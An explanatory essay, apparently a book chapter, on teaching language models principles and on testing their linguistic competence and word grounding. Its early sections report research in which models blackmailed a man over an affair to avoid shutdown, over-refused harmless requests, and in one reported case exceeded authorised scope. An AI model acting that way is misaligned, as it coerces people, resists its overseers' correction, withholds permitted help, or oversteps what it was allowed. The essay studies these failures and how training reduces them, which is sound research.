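Kutasov and colleagues also tried to teach the constitution more directly. They had Claude write many blog posts, podcast transcripts, reports and other documents that discussed the constitution, along with stories about AI systems that behaved well. They trained a base model (one that has learned from text but not yet from conversations) on this material, then on ordinary conversations so that it could answer users. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% when they used a large set of documents and emphasized stories.

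Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. The narration explained the character's thinking, so the stories showed reasons as well as actions. One set of about 12,000 stories portrayed healthy habits of mind, such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism. Adding this set to the documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether those habits mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI systems would have worked.

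A model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. To check for this, the researchers compared models trained on different mixtures of documents. Models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to give better answers to open questions and to blackmail less often. This correlation is some evidence that the documents affected more than recall, but it does not show how. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this difference remained even in Opus 4.5, so a model can evidently describe the right character without fully adopting it.

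The same information worked better as documents than as questions and answers, particularly for helping the model recall the constitution correctly. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model gets most of its knowledge from documents and learns how to use it from conversations.

The researchers next tested a smaller Claude model and found that the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards good responses. Misconduct continued to fall. When they added descriptions of software tools to the training conversations, misconduct fell faster, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. This result fits well with Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya's advice to vary the context.

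### Examples against stated principles

The study doesn't show that stated principles work better than examples. The advice set consists of explained examples, and the constitution guided the final version of every response. The blackmail figures come from a different starting model and a single honeypot, so the fall from 65% to 19% can't be compared with the fall from 22% to about 3%. Nobody trained one model on the constitution alone and another on an equal amount of unexplained examples.

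It also doesn't fully isolate the effect of giving reasons. In one transcript generated without the extra instruction, an assistant for ship repairs declines to sabotage a competitor. In one generated with it, the assistant refuses to falsify its performance data, lists its obligations, and decides to object openly through the proper channels. The second transcript shows more reasoning but also a better way to act. A fairer test would keep the same actions and remove only the reasons. The number of transcripts, at least, doesn't explain the results, because the researchers found similar results with exactly 8,000 in each set.

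The results show that verdicts can be a poor way to convey a requirement when people leave out the reasons for them. Reasons may help a learner eliminate rival rules. "I won't do this because it would deceive the people I work for" applies to fraud and forged records as well as sabotage, while "I won't do this" could be about almost anything. In explanation-based generalisation, the learner similarly uses a theory to decide which features of an example to keep. A language model may misread the explanation, as Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya fear, but in these experiments the explained examples worked much better.

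Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited range of situations and that they experimented mainly on small and medium-sized Claude models. They don't fully understand why the methods work, and other developers might get different results. They don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in its rewards, and they say their checks cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action. Independent replication would be valuable because Anthropic designed the training, the tests and the models that helped write the examples.

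### Harmfulness and refusal

A model that refuses the right requests may have learned which requests are harmful, or only which ones to refuse. These are hard to tell apart in ordinary use because models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, just as most of the pilots were either both licensed and experienced or neither. The requests that help tell them apart are the ones the model gets wrong, by refusing a harmless request or accepting a harmful one.

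Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used such mistakes to study three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They recorded each model's internal values, h, at the end of a request and again after the fixed markers that follow it. They then compared these with the average for harmful requests that the model had refused, μ_R, and the average for harmless requests it had accepted, μ_A:

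s = cos(h, μ_R) − cos(h, μ_A)

The function cos measures how closely two sets of values point in the same direction. A positive s means the request is closer to the harmful requests that were refused than to the harmless ones that were accepted, and a negative s means the reverse.

At the end of the request, the models' mistakes grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that a model accepted resembled other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused resembled other harmless ones. After the markers, the mistakes grouped by whether the model refused, though in Llama 2 this happened only in the later layers.

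The researchers altered these signals to test whether the models used them. They took harmless requests and added a question such as whether the request could cause harm, to which the right answer is "No". Strengthening the harmfulness signal tended to change the answer to something like "Certainly", as if the request were harmful. Strengthening the refusal signal still produced "No", which is also how a refusal would begin. These opposite answers to the same question are good causal evidence that the signals differ.

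The harmfulness signal also varied more across types of harm than the refusal signal did. These models therefore seem to distinguish several kinds of harm but respond to them through much the same mechanism. Further training that made a model accept harmful requests had little effect on the harmfulness signal, so the model could still recognise harm after its behaviour changed.

This affects how developers should deal with over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A model that refuses to explain how to "kill" the lights in a room may have mistaken the question for a request about violence. If so, it needs training on near misses that contrast harmless and harmful uses of the word. But on average, the harmless requests that Zhao and colleagues' models refused were already nearer to the accepted harmless ones at the first position. In such cases, the model needs training that connects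 its response to a distinction it can already make. The researchers also used the harmfulness signal to detect unsafe requests, and it performed about as well as a separate model trained for the task, or better.

The averages don't show that every refusal has this cause. "Harmfulness" here means whatever separates the requests in the researchers' datasets, and a signal could separate them without matching people's judgements about difficult cases. But the result for requests such as the one about lights suggests that the signal isn't just a response to alarming words.

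### Refusals learned by rote

Training can leave a rather weak connection between recognising harm and responding to it. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, gave two models 1,000 harmful and 1,000 ordinary requests. The most common five-word opening began about 1% of responses to ordinary requests, but more than 20% of responses to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". To learn such a response, a model has to detect harm but doesn't have to represent what is wrong with a particular request.

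The researchers then trained three versions of a model to answer harmful requests. One always gave the same refusal, one always gave the same irrelevant sentence, and one explained the problem with each request. The first two learned their responses equally easily, and soon gave them to new harmful requests too. What they learned about when to give the fixed response generalised well, but the content of that response was arbitrary.

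Both fixed responses also required unusually large changes to the network. On a batch of four requests, the gradient, which measures how strongly training pushes on the weights, had a size of 58.6 for the refusal and 54.4 for another arbitrary string. It was 26.2 for a fixed refusal with an explanation, and only 7.3 for responses written for each request, which were closer to what the model would already tend to write.

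Such responses also survived later training better. The researchers trained base models on either fixed refusals or specific explanations, then trained them further on ordinary material. The figures show how often the models responded harmfully to a separate set of harmful requests:

| Model and type of safety example | After safety training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% |
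| Qwen2.5-7B, specific explanations | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B, fixed refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B, specific explanations | 10.5% | 70.1% |

The explanations helped, but the models trained on them still gave harmful responses most of the time after further training. For Qwen2.5-7B, another method did almost as well, at 59.5%. Zhang and colleagues note that their gradient measurements do not separate the effect of explaining a request from the effects of length or familiar wording. Still, in both their retention results and Anthropic's study, safety training worked better when the examples addressed the particular case than when they mainly supplied the right response.

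### Recognising a limit and keeping to it

A model can behave unsafely because it lacks the relevant concept, or because it has the concept but doesn't act on it. In earlier tests, some models could define a concept but not use it, and the same can happen with moral terms. In one of the blackmail transcripts that Kutasov and colleagues reproduce, the model observed that using a man's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but it called this an ethical grey area, decided that its goal mattered more, and went ahead. After the advice training, a model in the same scenario considered blackmail, rejected it as manipulative, and accepted the shutdown.

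The first model needed to learn that its goal did not justify the blackmail, and the advice set repeatedly dealt with conflicts of that kind. More examples of what counts as blackmail would probably not have helped it much, though a model that failed to recognise blackmail would need them.

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The reports don't specify which kind of failure occurred. The model may have misidentified what it had permission to do. Permission is often unclear. For example, someone who asks an assistant to tidy up a project's files may not say whether that includes files other people use. Or the model may have identified the limits correctly and exceeded them to finish the task.

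Testers could investigate this by giving another copy of the model the same instructions and asking, before it starts work, which actions it is permitted to take. If its answers are wrong, the developers need clearer instructions or better examples of authorised and unauthorised actions. If the answers are right, the developers need to train and test the model on tasks where it could achieve more by exceeding its authority. In the meantime, they can enforce the limit outside the model, for instance by denying it access to the other files.

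## Testing linguistic competence

A model that exceeds its authority may have misunderstood the limit, or understood it and ignored it. Linguists face a similar question when a speaker makes a mistake. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that language on a particular occasion. Someone who says "the keys to the cabinet is on the table" probably knows that "keys" is plural but has lost track of the subject.

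"The mouse the cat caught squeaked" is a grammatical English sentence, in which "the cat caught" identifies the mouse. The same construction can also identify the cat, as in "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught squeaked." Most people cannot follow this at normal speed, but with pencil and paper they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse and the mouse squeaked. They need more time but no new rule, so linguists usually conclude that they have the competence to understand the sentence and that memory limits their performance.

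Nobody can observe competence directly. Even judging that a sentence sounds wrong is performance, because it takes attention and memory. Linguists infer that speakers know a rule when the rule, together with known limits on abilities such as memory, explains what the speakers do. A linguist can excuse any failure as a slip, but the excuse is reasonable only with separate evidence of the limit, such as mistakes that increase with sentence length and disappear when people have more time. The same standard should apply when someone blames a model's failure on the wording of the question.

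### Comparing two probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each word, given the words before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence. Researchers usually take logarithms, which they can add:

log P(sentence) = log p(word 1) + log p(word 2, given word 1) + …

In a minimal pair test, the model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, so guessing would be right half the time. The best-known collection, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (BLiMP), has about 67,000 English pairs, each testing a rule such as subject-verb agreement.

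One sentence's probability reveals little about its grammar. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which Chomsky made up in 1957, was very improbable but is grammatical. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why a pair can be more informative. They treat a sentence's probability as the product of how likely people are to express its message, m, and how likely they are to make the errors it contains. Let ε be the chance of an error and K the number of different errors someone could make. If the two sentences express the same message and differ by one error, then approximately

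P(grammatical) = P(m) × (1 − ε)

P(ungrammatical) = P(m) × (1 − ε) × ε/K

The first sentence is K/ε times as probable as the second, whatever message they share. With ε at 1% and K at 10, it is 1,000 times as probable. But if the sentences express different messages, the ungrammatical one can be more probable because its message is more common. The small model GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to "The moon emerge", presumably because people write about one moon far more often than several.

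Sentence length and word frequency can also determine the result. Suppose a model gives these invented log-probabilities to a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. The log-frequencies show how common each word is in general.

| Sentence | Log-probabilities in context | Total | Log-frequencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She enjoys swimming | −3, −8, −7 | −18 | −6, −12, −11 | −29 |
| She enjoys to swim | −3, −8, −6, −4 | −21 | −6, −12, −4, −11 | −33 |

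Hu and colleagues describe several ways to turn such numbers into a score. Four of them split evenly on this pair:

| Score | She enjoys swimming | She enjoys to swim | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −18 | −21 | Grammatical |
| Average per word | −6.00 | −5.25 | Ungrammatical |
| Total, corrected for word frequency | 11 | 12 | Ungrammatical |
| Average, corrected for word frequency | 3.67 | 3.00 | Grammatical |

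Averaging helps the ungrammatical sentence by spreading its improbability over four words instead of three. The correction for frequency subtracts each word's log-frequency, which raises the score with every word, so the longer sentence gains more. Yet the model has clearly learned something about "enjoys", since it assigns "to" about one-seventh of its general English probability after "She enjoys", and "swimming" about 55 times its general probability. Testers should therefore choose pairs of equal length with equally common words where they can, and settle on a score before they see the results.

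Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of standard English pairs. The differences in log-probability also tended to be larger when people had rated the two sentences further apart. But the models' scores separated unpaired sentences poorly. A randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most about 75% of the time, on any of the scores tested.

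### Asking for a judgement

Linguists usually ask people to rate sentences, often from 1 to 7, and a tester can ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical. Hu and colleagues object that answering requires more than knowledge of grammar. A model trained without the word "grammatical" could learn English structure equally well and still fail. They cite earlier findings that such questions underestimate what models have learned. Testers also need to score good and bad sentences separately, as GPT-5.2's tendency to reject definitions showed.

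Other researchers think the question is fair because people can answer it. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, cite experiments in which models were less accurate than people or gave less consistent answers to the same question. Adele Goldberg and colleagues repeated one of these experiments while restricting people's ability to reread the sentences. People then did worse, which closed the gap. Leivada and colleagues reply that this handicaps people with a memory limit that models don't share. They are right if the aim is to measure competence, because memory limits affect performance, so both people and models should be able to reread. The restricted version is still useful for comparing models' performance with that of people who can't reread freely.

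### What a low probability means

Leivada and colleagues took ordinary sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending in four ways. "Cold beer" is merely less frequent, "water cold" is ungrammatical, "cold tears" is an odd thing to want, and "cold laptops" makes no sense as a drink. They wrote 50 sentences of each kind and measured how much less probability eight models assigned to each one than to the original. They reasoned that if probability reflects grammar, reversing the words should cause the largest drop.

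All eight models gave a larger drop for sentences like the one about laptops than for reversed words. In seven models, the drop for reversed words did not differ significantly from the drop for odd sentences like the one about tears, and in the eighth the odd sentences caused the larger drop. Leivada and colleagues conclude that probability is too blunt a measure to reveal knowledge of grammar. They compare it to a diner's look of disgust. If the only fault a dish can have is too much salt, disgust is a reliable sign of too much salt, but in an ordinary restaurant it might mean too much oregano.

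Hu and colleagues' account predicts much the same result. "Cold laptops" is grammatical but expresses a very unlikely message, while "water cold" contains an error but expresses a common one, so either phrase could be less probable. Hu and colleagues also answer an earlier criticism, that a model with knowledge of grammar should have a probability threshold separating grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. No threshold could work, because sentences can be any length, and so infinitely many grammatical sentences are less probable than any given ungrammatical sentence with nonzero probability under the model.

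In a later version of their paper, Leivada and colleagues respond that this concedes part of their case, but that Hu and colleagues still infer too much from pairs in which only the grammar can go wrong. Each side seems to be right about a different inference. If a model consistently prefers the grammatical sentence in well-matched pairs, that is good evidence that it is sensitive to the rule, but a low probability alone is not evidence that it treats a sentence as ungrammatical. A person can say that the sentence about laptops is good English but absurd. To find out whether a model can also distinguish bad grammar from absurdity, testers need more than one number per sentence, and asking the model is an obvious way to get more information.

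### Words that nobody has heard before

A model might assign a higher probability to "the dogs bark" than to "the dogs barks" because it has seen the first sequence many times, even if it hasn't learned the rule for agreement. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko avoided this problem with children by using invented words. She showed them a picture of a birdlike creature and told them it was a wug, then showed them two and asked them to complete the sentence "There are two ___." Children who answered "wugs" could not have been repeating a word they had heard.

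*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) describes a test in which people and models had to inflect 30 invented words in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. The number of people who speak a language predicted the models' accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar did, presumably because larger communities produce more text to learn from. A language with simple rules may therefore be harder for a model than one with complex rules and more speakers.

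An invented word can have more than one reasonable form, so a fair test compares the model with the whole range of people's answers. For example, some Spanish verbs use an irregular stem in particular forms. "I put" is *pongo* and the subjunctive is *ponga*, but "you put" is *pones*. In a 2015 experiment, 107 native speakers saw two forms of each of 15 invented verbs, with stems that alternated in ways such as *bus-* and *but-*, and supplied a third. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) trained networks on real verbs and gave them the same task. The networks learned the irregular pattern, but none extended it to new verbs as people did. Since an invented verb has no established correct form, the networks can be wrong only about how Spanish speakers would continue from the same examples.

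### Structure in a network's internal values

In "The keys to the cabinet rattle", the word next to "rattle" is "cabinet", but the verb agrees with "keys". Linguists draw the sentence as a tree in which "rattle" is one step from "keys" and two from "cabinet". In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning looked for such trees in language models. They trained a probe to transform the model's values for each word so that the distance between two words matched the number of steps between them in the tree.

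Probing can reveal structure even in a model that answers questions badly. But a flexible enough probe can learn to construct the trees itself, using the model's values only to identify the words. Testers can check for this by training the same probe on a network with random weights. If it does nearly as well there, its success owes little to what the model learned in training. As with any probe, testers also have to alter the values to learn whether the model uses the structure.

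### Languages that nobody speaks

Other experiments test which languages a model learns easily, rather than what it knows after training. Linguists have found no language with a rule such as "put the word for *not* exactly three words after the verb". Grammatical rules apply to phrases, not to counted positions. Chomsky and others attribute this to innate human biases. They argue that language models lack these biases and would learn an "impossible" language, one with such counting rules, as easily as a real one.

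To test this, researchers alter a body of real text by some unnatural rule, train one network on the original and another on the altered version, and compare how well each predicts new text of its own kind. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 20 means the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues found that GPT-2 reached a lower perplexity on English than on altered versions of it, which suggested that the model shares some human preferences.

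Tim Hunter noticed a flaw in one of the comparisons. The verb ending came straight after the verb in the natural version, as in "He clean s his very messy bookshelf", but four words later in the unnatural version. The unnatural rule therefore involves counting and also puts the ending further from the verb, and either could make it harder to learn. To isolate the effect of counting, the natural version would need a link over the same distance that depends on phrase structure.

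*Anything Goes?* (2025) extends the comparison to more languages. GPT-2 tended to predict real languages better than impossible ones, but it had a higher perplexity on Russian, Turkish and Arabic than on English with the words shuffled in groups of three.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found even less of a preference. They trained GPT-2 on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of nine languages, and on six alterations of each. One alteration reversed every sentence, and another swapped each sentence's first and third tokens. A third put a marker three tokens after each verb, and was compared with a version that had the marker directly after the verb. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, close to the 27 expected by chance. In eight of the nine languages, the real version was easier than one with neighbouring tokens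 swapped, but it was easier than the reversed version in only two.

The studies used different tokenisers and training settings. Ziv and colleagues accept that this may explain why their result differs from Kallini's, but argue that a real bias shouldn't depend on such details. They also tested only GPT-2, which is small and old. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) reviews the literature and takes a firmer view. It concludes that models often learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, and that the languages they find difficult are simply more complex or random.

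That is roughly what we should expect of a learner without strong biases. Reversing a sentence loses no information, because reversing it again restores the original, so an ideal predictor would do equally well on both versions. What we know about humans is less certain. Nobody has raised a child in an impossible language, and Leivada and colleagues point out that the evidence from people is narrow. It consists mainly of findings that the brain's language areas become less active when people process such structures.

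These results matter a good deal for using language models as a theory of how children learn, but less for testing a finished model. A network may have learned English even if it could have learned backwards English just as easily.

### Asking for a linguist's analysis

Most people cannot name the parts of speech in sentences they use perfectly well. Tests of grammatical analysis therefore measure metalinguistic knowledge, or knowledge about a language, which a speaker may have little of. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Polishing Every Facet of the GEM*, collected 1,524 multiple-choice questions from official Korean exams for native speakers. They took people's scores from published exam results where they could, and otherwise paid at least ten people to answer each question.

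| Test-taker | Sounds | Sentence structure | Meaning | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.7% | 64.8% | 70.8% | 63.0% |
| o1-preview | 71.8% | 80.1% | 89.4% | 81.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.4% | 64.4% | 74.6% | 60.0% |
| Average of 27 models | 31.3% | 39.0% | 51.4% | 40.2% |

The exams mostly test rules that people learn at school, so the human score of 63% in the first row doesn't measure how well Koreans know Korean. People did relatively well on questions about how sounds change when they meet, beating the average model by more than 35 points. Kim and colleagues suspect that people answer these by recalling how the words are pronounced, which would make this category closer to a test of ordinary competence than the others. The results can't show that current models are behind people, because all the models tested are from 2025 or earlier and one had already passed the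 human average.

Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, turned a linguistic atlas into multiple-choice questions about 192 features of 2,660 languages, such as whether a language uses the same word for "hand" and "arm". GPT-4o, the best of the three older models tested, averaged 36.7%, better than the 23.4% expected from guessing but worse than the 53.9% for always choosing the most common answer. It scored 69.8% on English and 25.4% on Maricopa, a Native American language of Arizona. An English speaker who has never heard of Maricopa would do no better on it, so the low overall score is weak evidence about the models' competence in the languages they use.

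Minimal pairs show a similar pattern, though. Arčon and colleagues report that on MultiBLiMP, a set of pairs in 101 languages, models did well in languages with plenty of online text and much worse in the rest. This is better evidence of uneven competence because the pairs test the grammar itself, not facts about it.

In *The LALA Benchmark* (October 2026), Foster, McGillivray and colleagues tested 17 models on 236 questions that require explanations instead of multiple-choice answers. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote the questions, and people marked each answer from 0 to 2 against the question-writer's ideal answer. Claude Fable 5 earned 72.3% of the available marks, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 64.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 59.9%.

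In one question, someone says they have a lot of backstory to tell, and the other person replies, "Drop the lore man." The reply could mean "tell me" or "leave it out", and only an answer that accepted both readings could earn full marks. Gemini answered with the first reading and DeepSeek R1 with the second. Another question presents Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of a chatbot, and all 17 models scored zero for their explanations of the effect of the new style.

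Base models did extremely badly. DeepSeek V3 Base scored 2.7%, while the version trained further to respond to users scored 40.5%. Foster and colleagues conclude that this later training adds linguistic abilities piecemeal, without producing a general ability to analyse language. But base models got about 80% of Hu and colleagues' minimal pairs right, and MultiBLiMP's results suggest that later training can make models worse at such pairs. At least for grammar, it seems likelier that the further training mainly helps models explain what they know. The benchmark also included only two base models and gave them shorter answer limits. The markers could see which model had written each answer, and nobody gave the questions to people who hadn't seen the ideal answers.

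### Formal and functional competence

In 2024, Kyle Mahowald and colleagues distinguished formal from functional linguistic competence, which explains some of these contrasts. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's words and rules. Functional competence is the ability to use the language in the world, which also requires reasoning, general knowledge and a sense of what other people mean. "The car passed the cyclist at ten centimetres, so she was perfectly safe" is grammatical, but it shows poor functional competence because passing a cyclist that closely is dangerous. Mahowald and colleagues argued that language models had become very good at formal competence but remained unreliable at functional competence.

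By this division, BLiMP tests formal competence and the question about backstory tests mainly functional competence. Leivada and colleagues object that if models lacked knowledge of the world, they should not have given "a glass of cold tears" a low probability. The objection isn't strong, because "tears" rarely follows "glass of cold" in text, and a model could learn that without any knowledge of what people drink. But it does show that the probability a model gives a phrase can depend on both kinds of competence, so testers can use it to measure one only if they hold the other constant.

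Formal competence may also need less computing power than factual knowledge. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025) tested 23 models with 135 million to 32 billion weights. Their linguistic score combined BLiMP with tests of vocabulary and sentence meaning. Models ten times larger scored about 7 points higher on this measure and about 14 points higher on recall of facts. Size explained about half of the variation in linguistic scores and 81% of the variation in recall. One model with 3 billion weights had a linguistic score of 69%, and another with 32 billion scored 71%.

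The LALA results are less clear. Larger models had higher average marks when Foster and colleagues included estimated sizes for the three commercial models, but size and marks were not significantly related among the 14 models whose sizes are public. Those models differ in their training, which could hide an effect of size. Competence seems to grow with size, but slowly, and a small model with good training can beat a larger one.

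### The same test for people and models

Suppose testers want to know whether a model can tell bad grammar from absurd content. They write 100 sets of four sentences, such as "The driver parked the red car", "The driver parked the car red", "The driver parked the red soup" and "The driver parked the soup red". Other sets test different rules, and another 100 pairs use invented nouns, so that having seen the words together before can't help.

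People and models receive the same written instruction to accept a sentence if a native speaker could put it together that way, even if it describes something impossible. They also receive the same twelve practice sentences, with the correct answers explained. These cover only some of the rules in the test. Each person then judges a list containing one sentence from each set, and each run of the model judges one of the same lists in the same order.

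One group of people can reread and take as long as they like, and in the corresponding runs the model can reason before it answers. Another group has to answer quickly, and in those runs the model answers without reasoning. Testers also record people's reading times and, where they have access, the model's log-probabilities. They can then compare people's judgements with the model's, and reading times with log-probabilities, which are both signs of surprise. The percentages below are invented to show what testers might find.

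| Sentences accepted | People | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical and sensible | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| Grammatical but absurd | 85% | 82% | 30% |
| Ungrammatical, about something sensible | 10% | 12% | 40% |
| Ungrammatical and absurd | 8% | 9% | 5% |

Model 1 behaves much as people do. Correct grammar raises its acceptance by 82 points when the content is sensible and by 73 when it is absurd. If it does equally well with the invented nouns and the rules left out of its practice, that is strong evidence of formal competence. Mistakes it makes only when it has to answer immediately would not count against its competence, just as people's hurried mistakes don't count against theirs.

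Model 2 is more likely to accept an ungrammatical sentence about a car than a grammatical one about soup. If this continues after practice and with time to reason, it counts against the model's ability to judge grammar. The same is true if the model succeeds only on the rules it practised, or if its judgements change when testers replace one invented noun with another. But if Model 2's log-probabilities favour the grammatical sentence in nearly every pair, including pairs with invented nouns, it is sensitive to the rules even though it cannot use them to judge sentences. If it fails on both measures where people succeed, the testers have good reason to conclude that it hasn't learned those rules.

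## Where the comparison with a human speaker fails for text-trained models

A learner can have a concept without a stated rule, as people do when they master the grammar of a language without being able to state its rules. The argument that a model may be able to master "safe" in the same way, so developers need not worry that nobody can define it, also assumes that a model learns in roughly the same conditions as a speaker and that safety is the same kind of subject as grammar.

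### Words explained by other words

Suppose someone who knows no language gets a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every word they look up leads only to more characters, which they must look up in turn. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this example to introduce the symbol grounding problem. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes him asking how meaning could be "intrinsic to the system, rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". The formula that defined a pedestrian by legs and arms had the same problem.

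*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes the solution Harnad proposed to the problem. In his account, sensory representations connect a basic set of words to things, and people build the rest by combining those words. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

The symbol grounding problem was originally about programs that manipulated symbols by hand-written rules. A language model instead represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers that training adjusts according to how people use the word. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a similar problem remains, because a text-trained model gets its vectors from text alone.

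Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known version of this objection in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk but fails when the other islander needs help fighting off a bear. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it.

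Current chatbots have little trouble with the question about the bear, since their training text contains plenty of advice about bears. The octopus failed at least partly because it had read so little. But Bender and Koller could accept this and still deny that a fluent answer about bears shows any understanding of what a bear is.

### Two ways to be competent with a word

In 1997 the philosopher Diego Marconi distinguished inferential competence, the ability to relate words to other words, from referential competence, the ability to apply words to the world. This distinction makes the dispute easier to test. A person can have much more of one competence than the other. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems* (2023) gives the example of someone who knows something about what "aardvark" means but couldn't point one out, and suggests that text-only models know meanings in this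 way.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) lists the kinds of behaviour that show each competence. For "pedestrian", the tests might be:

| Inferential competence | Referential competence |
|---|---|
| Define the word, or translate it into German | Mark every pedestrian in a street scene |
| Work out from "a pedestrian is crossing" that somebody is in the road | Describe what is in front of the car |
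| Say whether someone pushing a bicycle counts | Obey the order "stop before you reach the pedestrian" |

A test of referential competence has to present the thing itself, or at least a picture or sensor reading, so the written descriptions in the test plan for "unsafe pass" can't test it. A model that calls a pass at 1.4 metres unsafe shows that it can relate "1.4 metres" to "unsafe", but it might be unable to recognise such a pass in a video.

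Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that inferential competence covers much of what people mean by "meaning". On their view, a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. Justice and prime numbers, for example, are not things anyone can point to. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar reply using the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between a word's reference, the thing it picks out, and its sense, roughly the way it presents that thing. On this account, a model might have the sense of "bear" without the reference.

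Text also contains a lot of information about how things in the world are related. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 some colour names with the numbers that specify each colour on a screen, and it then produced suitable numbers for other names. Other researchers compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 models trained only on images. They found that a linear transformation could map the vectors of one kind of model onto those of the other, and that larger models matched better. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers results like these as an answer to the octopus argument, and notes that the mapping needs very few matched pairs to start from.

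A learner that knows only how words relate to each other still needs to be shown what some of them refer to. Suppose it knows only that north is opposite south, that east is opposite west, and that the other pairs are at right angles. If it mistakes north for south and east for west, it will never find a contradiction. Showing it which way is north and which is east would settle all four words. This suggests that a text-trained model may need only a little pointing to apply many of its words, provided that the words are related in the same way as the things they refer to. That is plausible for colours and directions, but nobody has shown it for harm. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a matching structure cannot ground words by itself, because it is too easy to find some mapping between any two sets of things.

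### Borrowing a word's reference

People often talk about things they have never encountered and couldn't identify. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not be saying anything about anyone.

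Mandelkern and Linzen take their explanation from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name "Peano" goes back to Peano himself. Similarly, someone who can't tell elms from beeches can still say something false by calling an elm a beech, because experts and past usage determine which tree the word refers to. A language model's training text also comes from people writing about the world. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) therefore objects to treating written language as random marks. If a history of use is enough for reference, the model's word "Peano" may refer to Peano too.

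Whether text training is enough for a model's words to refer depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community or can otherwise inherit its words. Mandelkern and Linzen leave membership open. They suggest that a speaker may need at least an implicit intention to use words as others do, but they don't claim that models have one. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that someone who can sort final chess positions into wins and other results, but doesn't know that players are trying to win, lacks the concept of winning. Similarly, a speaker has to know what people aim at when they assert things. The paper expresses doubt that models make assertions, and concludes from this that they don't belong to any linguistic community. This argument depends on a contested theory of what it takes to have a concept. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald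 have defended the intermediate position that models are not members but their words still refer.

The community-based account is a good answer to the claim that a model's words cannot be about anything, but it makes reference so easy that it offers little reassurance about safety. Luke can refer to Peano without being able to recognise him. Similarly, a model's word "pedestrian" could refer to pedestrians even if the model fails to notice one at a crossing, just as a person can refer to beeches and still mistake an elm for one. A self-driving car needs referential competence, which nobody can acquire from experts merely by using their words.

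### Images, actions and pointing

Many current models are not trained on text alone. Vision-language models also train on captioned pictures, which give them examples of what words apply to. This weakens the octopus argument a good deal and makes referential tests possible, but the results so far are uneven. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that such models have had trouble with relations as basic as "left of" and "under", and that many of the known problems persist in 2026.

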